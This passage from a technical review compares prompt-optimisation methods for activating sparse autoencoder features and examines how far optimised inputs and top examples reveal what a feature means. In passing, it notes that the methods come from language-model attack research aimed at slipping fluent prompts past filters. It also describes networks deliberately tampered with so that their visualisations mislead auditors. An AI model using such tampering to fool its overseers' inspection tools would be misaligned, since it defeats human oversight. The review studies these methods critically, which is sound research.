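Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on more features and without a limit on cross-entropy. They sampled 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers spread through the model, and compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and the beam search BEAST. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%.

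On average, GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones, and the two often failed on different features. This may be why ADAPT, which uses both kinds of search, matched or beat every other method's average in all six layers.

Besides the activation ratio, Cardoso and colleagues recorded where each prompt would rank among the feature's top 15 dataset examples, from 1 if it beats all of them to 16 if it beats none. The rank is less sensitive than the ratio to a single extreme dataset example. If a feature's top examples have activations of 40, 12, 11 and 10, a prompt that reaches 20 has a ratio of only 0.5 but ranks second.

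Features that need a lot of context may score lower on both measures, because ADAPT's prompts have 10 tokens, while a dataset example can include a much longer passage before the token where the feature activates most strongly.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about EPO and GCG

EPO beats GCG on 92.4% of features in ContextBench, but GCG beats EPO on 63.2% in the tests by Cardoso and colleagues. The two comparisons differ in several ways.

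| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that count | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | All |
| Activation measured | Highest on any token | Last token |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| GCG search | One prompt per run | Six independent prompts, best one counts |
| EPO search | Population of eight | One population of six |

Restricting cross-entropy puts GCG at a large disadvantage because it does not optimise for fluency. About 90% of EPO's texts for the Gemma features fell within the allowed cross-entropy range, but only about 40% of GCG's did. GCG had no eligible text for about a fifth of the features. The published percentages fit a comparison over 79 features, so the benchmark seems to have left out those features, and EPO won on nearly all the rest.

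The other study compares the methods only on raw activation, which puts EPO at a disadvantage. Several members of EPO's population have heavy fluency penalties, with weights of up to 15, so part of its search goes towards text that is more fluent but activates the feature less. GCG optimises only for activation, and the study uses the best of its six independent prompts. Taking the best of six is a considerable advantage, because even runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the dataset maximum.

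The restriction on cross-entropy doesn't explain the whole difference. When Graham and colleagues include texts of any cross-entropy, EPO still has the higher average ratio, at 3.33 against 2.18 for GCG, even though EPO's average includes prompts selected for fluency. This is probably because EPO searched more, developing eight prompts at a time while GCG developed only one.

A second experiment in the same benchmark supports this explanation. When the target was the average activation over all tokens, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of features, even within the cross-entropy range. GCG contributed 2,391 texts to this experiment and EPO 1,196, whereas in the first experiment GCG contributed 306 and EPO 838. The method with more texts won both times. The target also changed, so the amount of search may not be the only cause, but neither benchmark shows that one algorithm is better than the other given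 the same amount of computation.

### Whether fluency helps interpretation

Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts because fluent text is more likely to occur when people use the model. They also expect fluent prompts to reveal more about the mechanism behind a feature and to represent patterns that generalise.

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency matters this much. They point out that the algorithms come from research on attacking language models, where an attacker needs fluent text to get past filters that reject improbable prompts. A researcher studying a feature faces no such filter. An attack can also succeed through many mechanisms, while a search for an SAE feature already specifies which part of the model to activate.

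They tested two ways fluency might still help. First, a fluency penalty might guide the search away from poor local maxima. They ran GCG with a constant penalty on 50 mostly difficult features, using weights from 0.3 to 9. Heavier penalties lowered the activations, which is evidence against this idea, but the runs don't rule out that a delayed penalty like ADAPT's could help.

The second was that fluent prompts might be easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for 60 features. For each feature they saw three prompts in random order, from GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT. They also saw dataset examples and an explanation of the feature written by the researchers. They rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). A score of 3 meant that the rater could understand the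 pattern only with the help of the other information. Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

For GCG, activation and rating correlated at 0.645, even though nothing in the search favoured readable text. Nearly all the GCG prompts with an activation ratio above 1 were interpretable. Adding the penalty did not significantly change the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than those from either version of GCG.

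The correlation means activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation may be lower in a random sample of features, because Cardoso and colleagues added 10 of the 60 features for having ratios above 1, and including more extreme cases tends to raise a correlation. The raters could also see the explanation, so they were judging whether a prompt matched a known pattern, which is easier than working from the prompt alone.

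The penalty result is weaker evidence against fluency than it first appears. Fifty of the features came from the last three layers in the study, where a given penalty weight matters least. With a weight of 1, for instance, lowering cross-entropy from 10 to 5 counts only as much as raising activation from 60 to 65. The raters saw no prompts made with the heavier penalties. ADAPT, which had the best ratings, also uses a fluency penalty late in its search. Without ratings for ADAPT with no penalty, it is impossible to tell whether its prompts were clearer because of their higher activations, their fluency or both.

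The 2024 project found cases that favour each side. For the feature that responds to "quite", some of the highest-activating prompts just repeated the word many times, so the project displayed more fluent prompts with lower activations. Another feature, which responds to warnings about explicit material, seemed to depend on only a few tokens just before the one where it fires. A heavier penalty would have made the rest of the prompt more fluent without revealing anything more about the feature.

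A prompt can also be mostly unreadable but clear in the part that relates to the features. Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to activate two features at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets. The resulting prompt was "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the", in which "Stark magnet" combines the Marvel character Tony Stark with a magnet.

Cross-entropy measures only whether text reads naturally. It does that well: five people rated 80 passages from another part of ContextBench, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with fluency as measured by cross-entropy. But a natural sentence may contain one word that activates the feature and thirty that don't, so fluency is more useful for learning when a feature would fire in ordinary text than for identifying what it detects.

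### Which features are hard to find

Graham and colleagues classified features by three properties, which Cardoso and colleagues then turned into measurements. Density is the fraction of tokens in a dataset on which the feature is active. Locality describes how far the activation is concentrated on one token. For $N$ top dataset examples, where $a_i^{(j)}$ is the feature's activation on token $i$ of example $j$, it is

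$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_i a_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i a_i^{(j)}}.$$

An example with activations 0, 0, 9 and 0 contributes 1, and one with activations 3, 3, 3 and 3 contributes 0.25. Token diversity is the number of different tokens on which the top examples peak, ignoring capitalization, divided by the number of examples. If four examples peak on "off", "Off", "off" and "away", the diversity is 0.5.

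In ContextBench, feature diversity made the largest difference to activation ratios. All three EPO methods had clearly higher ratios for features that respond to many different tokens, while GCG's rose less. Locality had a smaller effect. Every method did much better on features that are active over a phrase than on those that fire on a single token. Most improved only a little more on features active over a whole passage, and EPO-Assist did slightly worse on these than on phrase-level features. Ratios were highest for features of medium density.

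These effects are difficult to separate because narrow features tend to be narrow in more than one way. Of the 81 features with low diversity in the full set, 50 were also highly local, compared with 12 of the 57 with high diversity. Some combinations of the three properties had only two features in the Gemma results.

A low ratio can also mean either that the search failed or that the dataset already contains an example close to the highest activation possible. The second is probably true of a feature that fires only on the word "off". A search that finds "off" has recovered the pattern, even if its ratio is only about 1. A feature that responds to many related words gives the search more room, because it can put several of them into one text, as EPO did with phrases for the "example" neuron. High diversity may therefore be an advantage partly because the dataset examples are easier to beat.

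Other narrow features are hard to find. Cardoso and colleagues compare searching for a rare, highly local feature to looking for a needle in a haystack, since the pattern may be a single token in the whole vocabulary. Until the search tries that token, the gradient may give no guidance. Because of interference, a prompt may also activate the feature slightly through a related concept, and improving that prompt can lead the search away from the right token.

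Cardoso and colleagues selected difficult features for their experiments by measuring how quickly GCG approached the dataset's highest activation. They averaged the ratio of GCG's activation to that maximum over all iterations and all six prompts, then took the inverse, so a feature on which GCG averages half the dataset maximum has a hardness of 2. By this measure, later layers had more hard features, though a feature can also score as hard if GCG finds the pattern slowly.

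Graham and colleagues suspect that the ratios are lower at high density because very dense features introduce noise. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) takes the view that such features are a real part of what SAEs learn. This doesn't settle the question for ContextBench, which excluded the densest features, but it is a reason not to dismiss a dense feature as noise just because a search does poorly on it.

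Some features are hard to interpret even after a successful search. Cardoso and colleagues mention features that depend on the structure of a text, and others that make a particular next word more likely. A prompt for the second kind contains text that could come before the word, but may not contain the word itself, so the raters also saw the model's three most likely next tokens after each prompt.

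### The lack of a neuron baseline

ContextBench and the evaluation of ADAPT do not include neurons, so they cannot show that prompt search works better on SAE features than on neurons. Thompson and colleagues tested neurons in a different model, with 12-token prompts and a different search budget. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) covered more neurons, 924 chosen at random from BERT's 12 layers, but it used gradient ascent to optimise single-word inputs, which would miss any pattern that needs a phrase.

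A fair comparison would use randomly chosen neurons and SAE features from the same layer, with the same prompt length and computation for each search. A feed-forward layer would make a better test than the residual stream, whose coordinates would be an easy baseline to beat. Raters would describe the pattern they saw in each set of prompts without knowing whether it came from a neuron or a feature. Activation ratios could not replace these descriptions, because EPO's prompts for neuron 1000 of layer 3 in Pythia-12B activated it more strongly than the dataset examples did but had no clear pattern.

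## What a maximally activating input shows about a feature

When an image optimised for an SAE feature shows a strawberry, it is tempting to conclude that the feature detects strawberries. The search itself establishes much less, namely that this one image produces a certain activation. Getting from there to what the feature means takes four premises:

1. The search came close to the highest activation that a readable input can produce.
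2. The pattern in the optimised input also causes the feature's ordinary, weaker activations.
3. The network processes the optimised input in much the same way as natural ones.
4. People who look at the input recognise the pattern that matters.

Any of these can be false even when the image looks clear. Much of the evidence about them comes from work on neurons, done before SAEs became common.

### How close the search comes to the maximum

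Repeated prompt searches for the same neuron can end at very different activations, and nobody knows the true maximum of a feature in a large network. Searches on image models seem more stable. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that searches started from different random images often converge to similar results.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every search that starts from noise may reach the same local maximum and miss the others. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports clearly different images for the same neuron when the search starts from averaged photographs instead of noise.

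Regularisers are also designed to keep the search away from the unrestricted maximum, so the premise covers only readable inputs. The activation ratio is a partial check on the search. A ratio below 1 means the search missed an input that activates the feature more strongly, but even with a ratio above 1, the true maximum could be much higher.

It does little harm if the search finds an input that activates the feature moderately less than the true maximum, because that input still shows something that activates the feature. Missing a whole kind of activating input matters more.

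### Strong and ordinary activations

Even a search that finds the exact maximum can mislead, as the two-neuron layer shows. Its third feature, which detects concept C, has encoder weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1.1. If an input contains the concepts A, B and C at strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 0 and 1, the feature's value before its threshold is

$$z_3 = (a + 0.71c) + (b + 0.71c) - 1.1 = a + b + 1.41c - 1.1.$$

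Increasing any of the three strengths raises this value, so an optimiser that is free to vary them sets all three to 1. Suppose each concept occurs in 1% of natural inputs, independently of the others and always at full strength.

| Concepts present | Inputs per million | Neuron 1 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,801 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 9,801 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 9,801 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 99 | 1 | 0.9 |
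| A and C | 99 | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| B and C | 99 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1.71 | 2.31 |

The optimiser returns a mixture of all three concepts, which occurs naturally once in a million inputs. But C appears in 99% of the inputs that activate the feature, and in 97% it appears without A or B. The ten strongest dataset examples would also be mixtures, one with all three concepts and nine with two. Someone comparing them could still identify C, because it appears in all ten while A and B each appear in only some, but they couldn't make this comparison with a single optimised image.

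The limit or penalty placed on the image can determine whether the picture shows C alone or a mixture. If the three strengths may add up to at most 1, the best input is C alone, and the feature reaches 0.31. If their squares may add up to at most 1, the best input has A and B at 0.5 and C at 0.71, and the feature reaches 0.9.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) consider a user who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, and who must predict the unit's activation on other inputs. Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. The user also can't reliably tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

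Knowing which inputs maximise and minimise a function does not determine its values at other inputs. Let $p$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 1, and compare the functions $0.9p + 0.1q$ and $0.1p + 0.9q$. Both are highest at (1, 1), where they equal 1, and lowest at (0, 0), where they equal 0, but at (1, 0) the first equals 0.9 and the second 0.1. An SAE's encoder applies a similarly simple function to the layer's activation vector before the threshold, so the same ambiguity can arise there. The activation vector also depends on the image through many nonlinear layers.

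These proofs concern guarantees, and an inference without a guarantee can still be right most of the time. Researchers can also test such an inference directly. In the toy layer, removing one concept at a time from the optimised mixture would suggest that all three matter, because each removal lowers the activation but none reduces it to zero. Presenting each concept alone is more informative, because it shows that only C activates the feature. For real features, examples from the whole range of activations, like those Gorton sampled in InceptionV1, show whether the pattern at the maximum also holds at lower activations.

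### Optimised inputs and natural ones

An optimised image is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may handle it differently. The gradient ascent that makes visualisations can also make adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a classifier to give the wrong answer. Zhu and Cangelosi use it for both.

Geirhos and colleagues exploited this difference to build networks whose visualisations are false. In one version they started from the last layer of InceptionV1, where one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier to output $e = 1$ for photographs and $e = 0$ for images from any stage of a feature visualisation, which it did with 99.49% accuracy. They then built a new unit that, with a large constant $k$, computes

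$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u_{\text{doughnut}} - k e) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{\text{feather}} - k(1 - e)).$$

The first term in the unit's activation is zero for a photograph, so the unit responds to feathers. The second term is zero during feature visualisation, so the optimiser produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues could also swap the visualisations of all the units in a layer, or make them show the Mona Lisa. Swapping them all lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

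Their other method, which needs no classifier, adds a filter with a bias so negative that it never activates on a training image. Optimised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs, so they overcome the bias, and the added filter then determines what the visualisation shows. In a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

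Both networks behaved this way only because somebody had tampered with them. They give an auditor good reason not to rely on visualisations of a model that another party supplied, but they do not show that ordinary networks do the same. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an unaltered InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by the optimised image for a class, such as "cat", with those produced by photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

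An optimised image of a cat can have odd colours and textures and still have the right shape, so a low score in the earliest layers is not alarming. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that the middle layers, which respond to things like object parts, should have matched. They tested only class outputs and one visualisation method, so their result doesn't settle how well images of SAE features in earlier layers would score. Researchers could test those images in the same way, using a feature's dataset examples in place of photographs of a class.

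With an SAE, unlike with neurons, one can also check how well the activation vector of the optimised input is reconstructed. In the toy layer, the decoder reconstructs C exactly. For the mixture of all three concepts, the true vector is (1.71, 1.71), but feature 3 has an activation of 2.31 and a decoder column of (2.25, 2.25), so the SAE reconstructs the vector as about (5.2, 5.2). An error much larger than is usual on natural inputs suggests that the optimiser has left the range that the SAE learned to reconstruct.

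Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also advise combining it with dataset examples, though they note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

### What people can predict from the images

If an optimised image shows people what a unit responds to, they should be able to predict which photographs will activate it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in two laboratory experiments with 10 and 23 participants. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The two photographs came from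 the top and bottom of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised reference images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and almost four seconds faster when they answered correctly. In the second experiment, participants who saw only one strongly activating image scored about 65% if it was optimised and 73% if it was a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did not do significantly better on channels that researchers had chosen for their clear images than on random ones.

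Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task, because someone can match a new photograph to nine similar ones without knowing what in them activates the channel. Borowski and colleagues reply that these images are meant to explain how a network treats natural inputs. That is reasonable, but matching similar photographs does not test whether optimised images are better at showing what causes the activation, which was the main argument for making them.

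In a later experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a channel. In one copy, they placed a square patch where it reduced the activation most. In the other, they placed it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Each of five groups of 50 crowdworkers saw a different kind of reference image or none.

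People were right about 68% of the time with optimised images, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the important part. People with no reference images were right 60% of the time, and only that group differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. A simple rule, choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, was right 63% of the time.

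When the task was about causes, photographs were no longer more helpful than optimised images, but they were not less helpful either. The patch was always a square of the same size, so it could not isolate small or irregular causes, which may have hidden some of what people had learnt from the optimised images.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, which again used the task of choosing between two photographs. It tested 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine image models. With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80%, higher than with optimised images in every model for which the researchers made both. They made no optimised images for the vision transformers. They then repeated the task for two models, using slightly less extreme photographs as the options, from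 around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images and also dropped sharply with photographs.

Optimised images hardly helped people recognise photographs at the 99th percentile of activation, even though these were still among the strongest 1% or so. This is the best evidence against assuming that the pattern at the maximum explains ordinary activations. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the photographs might belong to a separate kind of response, which would have made the task unfair, but the activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak.

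All three experiments tested neurons, many of which are presumably polysemantic. An optimised image that shows one of a neuron's patterns doesn't help people predict its activation on a photograph that contains another, so SAE features might be easier to predict. However, the 2023 study found no notable link between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people could predict its activation. If SAE features are easier to predict than neurons, sparsity alone is unlikely to be the reason.

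Some of the poor results may also be due to how the images were made, since Fel and colleagues found that MACO images helped people and older Fourier images did not. For SAE features, Kim and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues collected clarity ratings. Prediction is a harder test, because a person can find an image clear and still be wrong about what activates the feature.

### Clear patterns in the top examples

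Dataset examples are the usual check on an optimised input, but the ones that activate a feature most can also mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of the language model BERT, which represents each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set alone would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have nothing obvious in common.

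Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, some contained those with the highest values along a random direction, and some contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

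The result for random directions is the most troubling for work on SAEs because it means that a clear pattern in ten top examples is no evidence that a direction is special, at least in this layer of BERT. A study that reports clear top examples for SAE features should therefore compare them with top examples for random directions from the same layer.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes:

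- **Separate datasets.** The four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region in each.
- **Similar neighbours.** Sentences that lie close together in this space tend to resemble each other. The top sentences in a direction are often close together, so they share a subject even if the direction does not represent it.
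- **Eager annotators.** One annotator reported 40 patterns for 25 directions, while another reported 23 for 40.

The same thing can happen in the toy layer. If a dataset never contains C, feature 3 activates only when A and B occur together, so every activating example supports the label "A with B". If A and B never occur together in the dataset, every activating example contains C.

Some directions do have a meaning that holds across datasets, but finding them requires several datasets and more than the top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five bands and counted how often common words occurred in each. In a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce in four datasets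 at once.

Optimised inputs have an advantage over dataset examples because the optimiser can combine things that a particular dataset never contains. When an optimised input and the top examples from several datasets agree, they are much stronger evidence of what the feature responds to than any of them alone.

### Several optimised inputs as a test of monosemanticity

A set of deliberately different inputs can reveal patterns that a single optimised input misses. The multifaceted method of 2016 produces such a set by giving gradient ascent different starting points. For a neuron in a hidden layer, it works as follows:

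1. Collect the photographs that activate the neuron most, for example the top 1,000 out of 50,000.
2. Record the activation vector that each photograph produces in the network.
3. Reduce these vectors to two dimensions and divide them into a chosen number of clusters, usually ten.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run gradient ascent from each average image.

For the output neuron "bell pepper", the images included red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. For "grocery store", they included rows of produce and the front of a shop. The images for each neuron differ greatly, but this doesn't make the neuron polysemantic, because they share an obvious subject.

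Hidden neurons can be harder to judge. Images generated to activate one of them seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver, and the photographs that activated it most also contained whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the neuron might detect "something underwater", or that their clusters had mixed several kinds of photograph. Two other visualisation methods did not show which explanation was right.

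To turn this into a test, researchers would have to decide in advance how different two inputs must be. The 2019 survey raises this as an open question, along with how to measure the difference. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure, since a red pepper and a green one can be further apart than two unrelated green objects. It would be better to mix the images for many units and ask people to sort them by subject, without telling them which unit each image came from.

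Two inputs that both activate a unit strongly, but that people place in different groups, would be evidence against monosemanticity. Each input should still activate the unit after the researcher removes anything the two share. Natural examples of both kinds should also activate the unit, which guards against patterns that work only on unnatural inputs.

Failing to find such a pair would be weaker evidence in the unit's favour, because different starting points do not always lead to different images. In one case Nguyen and colleagues describe, searches that began from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended with a yellow dog. They also had to set the number of clusters by hand. A strong enough explicit reward for variety has the opposite problem, because it will produce different images for any unit. Researchers should therefore use the same settings for SAE features, neurons and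 random directions from the same layer.

The cut-off for a strong activation also matters. If a researcher keeps only inputs that reach at least half of the unit's maximum, the cut-off for neuron 1 of the toy layer is about 0.86. Every combination in the table that passes it contains A, so the neuron looks like a monosemantic detector of A, even though C alone activates it at 0.71. A cut-off based on ordinary activations, such as 0.3, includes C and shows that the neuron is polysemantic.

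With that lower cut-off, feature 3 fails as well, because A and B together activate it without C. But only 1% of the inputs that activate feature 3 lack C, whereas half of those that activate neuron 1 contain C but not A. Diverse optimisation can reveal a second pattern, but measuring how often that pattern accounts for activation requires natural data.

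## What monosemantic means and how neurons and SAE features compare

So far, "monosemantic" has loosely meant responding to one kind of input. To compare neurons and SAE features in numbers, researchers have to decide what counts as one kind, and whether weak responses matter as much as strong ones. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, note that the field has no agreed definition. Published measures rest on at least four:

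- The peak definition asks whether one describable concept accounts for the inputs that activate a unit most.
- The whole-range definition asks whether the same concept also accounts for the unit's weaker activations.
- The similarity definition asks whether all the inputs that activate the unit resemble one another.
- The separation definition asks whether the unit's activations for one concept differ from its activations for other concepts.

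### Three hard cases

These definitions can disagree about the same unit, as three invented examples show.

| Unit | Peak | Whole range | Similarity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on the word "bank" in texts about rivers or money | Passes | Passes as "the word bank" | High for words, low for subjects | Fails if the concepts are finance and geography |
| Fires equally for all animals | Passes | Passes | Lower than for a koala unit | Fails if the concepts are species |
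| Fires strongly for parrots, weakly for rulers | Passes as "parrots" | Fails | Fairly high | Passes |

If a unit responds to the word "bank" and most texts containing that word are about money, its strongest examples may all be about money too, and a person would probably label it "financial institutions". That label satisfies the peak definition but fails the whole-range definition if the unit also responds to a river bank at a lower activation. The label "the word bank" satisfies both. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, accept that monosemanticity is relative in this way and define it against a fixed set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

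Similarity measures give a unit that responds to animals a lower score than one that responds only to koalas, because a koala and a fish don't look much alike. This is a problem because "animal" is a valid concept too.

The unit for parrots and rulers is the only one of the three that most people would call polysemantic. It passes the separation test because it activates at different levels for parrots and rulers.

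### Scoring written descriptions

The first comparisons of neurons and SAE features relied on descriptions. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had someone rate features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, and the features scored much higher. The examples covered different levels of activation, so the ratings apply to both the whole-range and peak definitions. The neurons were a reasonable baseline because the layer applied a nonlinear function to each one separately.

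In the same year, Cunningham and colleagues used a language model as the judge. The model reads example texts, describes the unit, and then uses the description to predict the unit's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On average, SAE features scored higher than individual coordinates and directions from several standard decomposition methods. Much of this comparison was on the residual stream, where individual coordinates are a weak baseline.

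A description's score depends on the unit, the model that writes the description, the model that uses it (the judge), and the test texts. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test texts would probably contain neither. If the judge only has to say whether the feature fires, it would then correctly answer no every time, and the description "Socrates" would get a perfect score even though it omits Los Angeles.

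*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shows a different weakness in such tests. Many of them use "fuzzing", in which a language model receives a description and a text with some tokens marked, and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description. The paper examines fuzzing data for features of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, where the activating texts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is always the peak. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked gets almost every item right without using the description. A high fuzzing score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a description is correct, whether it describes a neuron or an SAE feature.

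Templeton and colleagues tested how specific features are to their supposed concepts. They had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate texts that activate a feature on a scale from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the concept cleanly identifies the activating words). They chose features with straightforward meanings, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and warn that these are not representative.

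### Testing the whole range

Zhang and Wang's own test, DAME, checks whether a description accounts for differences in how strongly a feature activates. They divide each feature's activations into low, medium and high, and show a language model one example from each group without the activation values. The model has to order the three examples by activation strength using only the description. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

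One experiment used 80 synthetic features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the high and middle activations. DAME ranked the correct description higher for all 80 features. A test based on rating activation strength on a fixed scale did so for 67, and tests based only on whether the feature fired did so for at most 22.

DAME is a stricter test than the whole-range definition requires. For example, a feature could fire only for parrots, but more strongly when the parrot is in the centre of the picture. The description "parrots" would then be correct for every activation but would not predict which activations are stronger.

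Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features in language models. They grouped the features by dominance, the average share of the SAE's total activation that a feature contributes. The most dominant quarter had an average accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65.2% of the SAEs and was larger for some designs. In BatchTopK SAEs, accuracy rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant difference, perhaps because the ones tested had many features active at once.

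This matters for comparisons with neurons because most studies weight every feature equally in the average. The ten features that fire most often typically contribute 7.8% of an SAE's activation on an input, even in SAEs with thousands of features. A researcher who follows the strongest features on a text will see these disproportionately often, so an equally weighted average may make the SAE look slightly more interpretable than it is in use.

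### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can sum it up in a sentence, as long as people can recognise which texts activate it.

Their main test uses five short texts. Four activate the feature and come from the same tenth, or decile, of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, does not activate it. Each text has highlighted tokens, but the intruder's are chosen at random. The task is to pick the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

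Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They averaged 65% accuracy, and 78% on examples from the highest deciles. If a person either recognises the intruder or guesses at random, 65% accuracy means recognising it about 56% of the time. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

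The results by decile are relevant to the whole-range definition. Accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points from the strongest activations to the weakest, but remained above chance. The features that did best overall stayed above 75% even in the low deciles.

A high score does not rule out polysemanticity, though. Suppose a unit responds equally often to parrots and rulers, and a person can easily recognise both. Among four random activating examples, the split is:

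| Split | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 1/8 | 1 |
| Two of each | 3/8 | 1 |
| Three of one, one of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The person would find the intruder 75% of the time, which is above the average for SAE features. Intruder detection is therefore a good test of whether activating examples have recognisable patterns, but a poor test of whether they have only one.

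Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five texts activate the feature but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature is monosemantic and simply on or off, the five should look alike, and accuracy at picking the odd one out should be about 20%, which is chance. The language model Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when four texts came from the highest decile and one from the lowest. When one strong example was among four weak ones, it did worse than chance, at around 13%.

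A graded concept, such as how angry a text is, could explain why strong and weak examples differ, but it should make the odd one out about equally easy to find whether it is the strong example or the weak one. Another explanation is that the strongest examples share a pattern that many weaker ones lack. A strong example placed among weak, varied ones might then look like the most typical of the group. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features cannot be both monosemantic and on-or-off.

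They did not run the test on neurons, so the 65% says nothing directly about whether SAE features are better.

### The MonoSemanticity score

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) applied the similarity definition to neurons and SAE features. They trained SAEs on the activations of CLIP's image network, using photographs from ImageNet. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures the similarity between images that activate a unit, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly.

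A separate image network, usually DINOv2, turns every test image into an embedding. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and $\tilde a_n$ is the result for image $n$. The score is the weighted average

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

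For example, suppose a unit has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of parrots and 0.5 on a photograph of a ruler. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photograph.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parrots | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| First parrot and ruler | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
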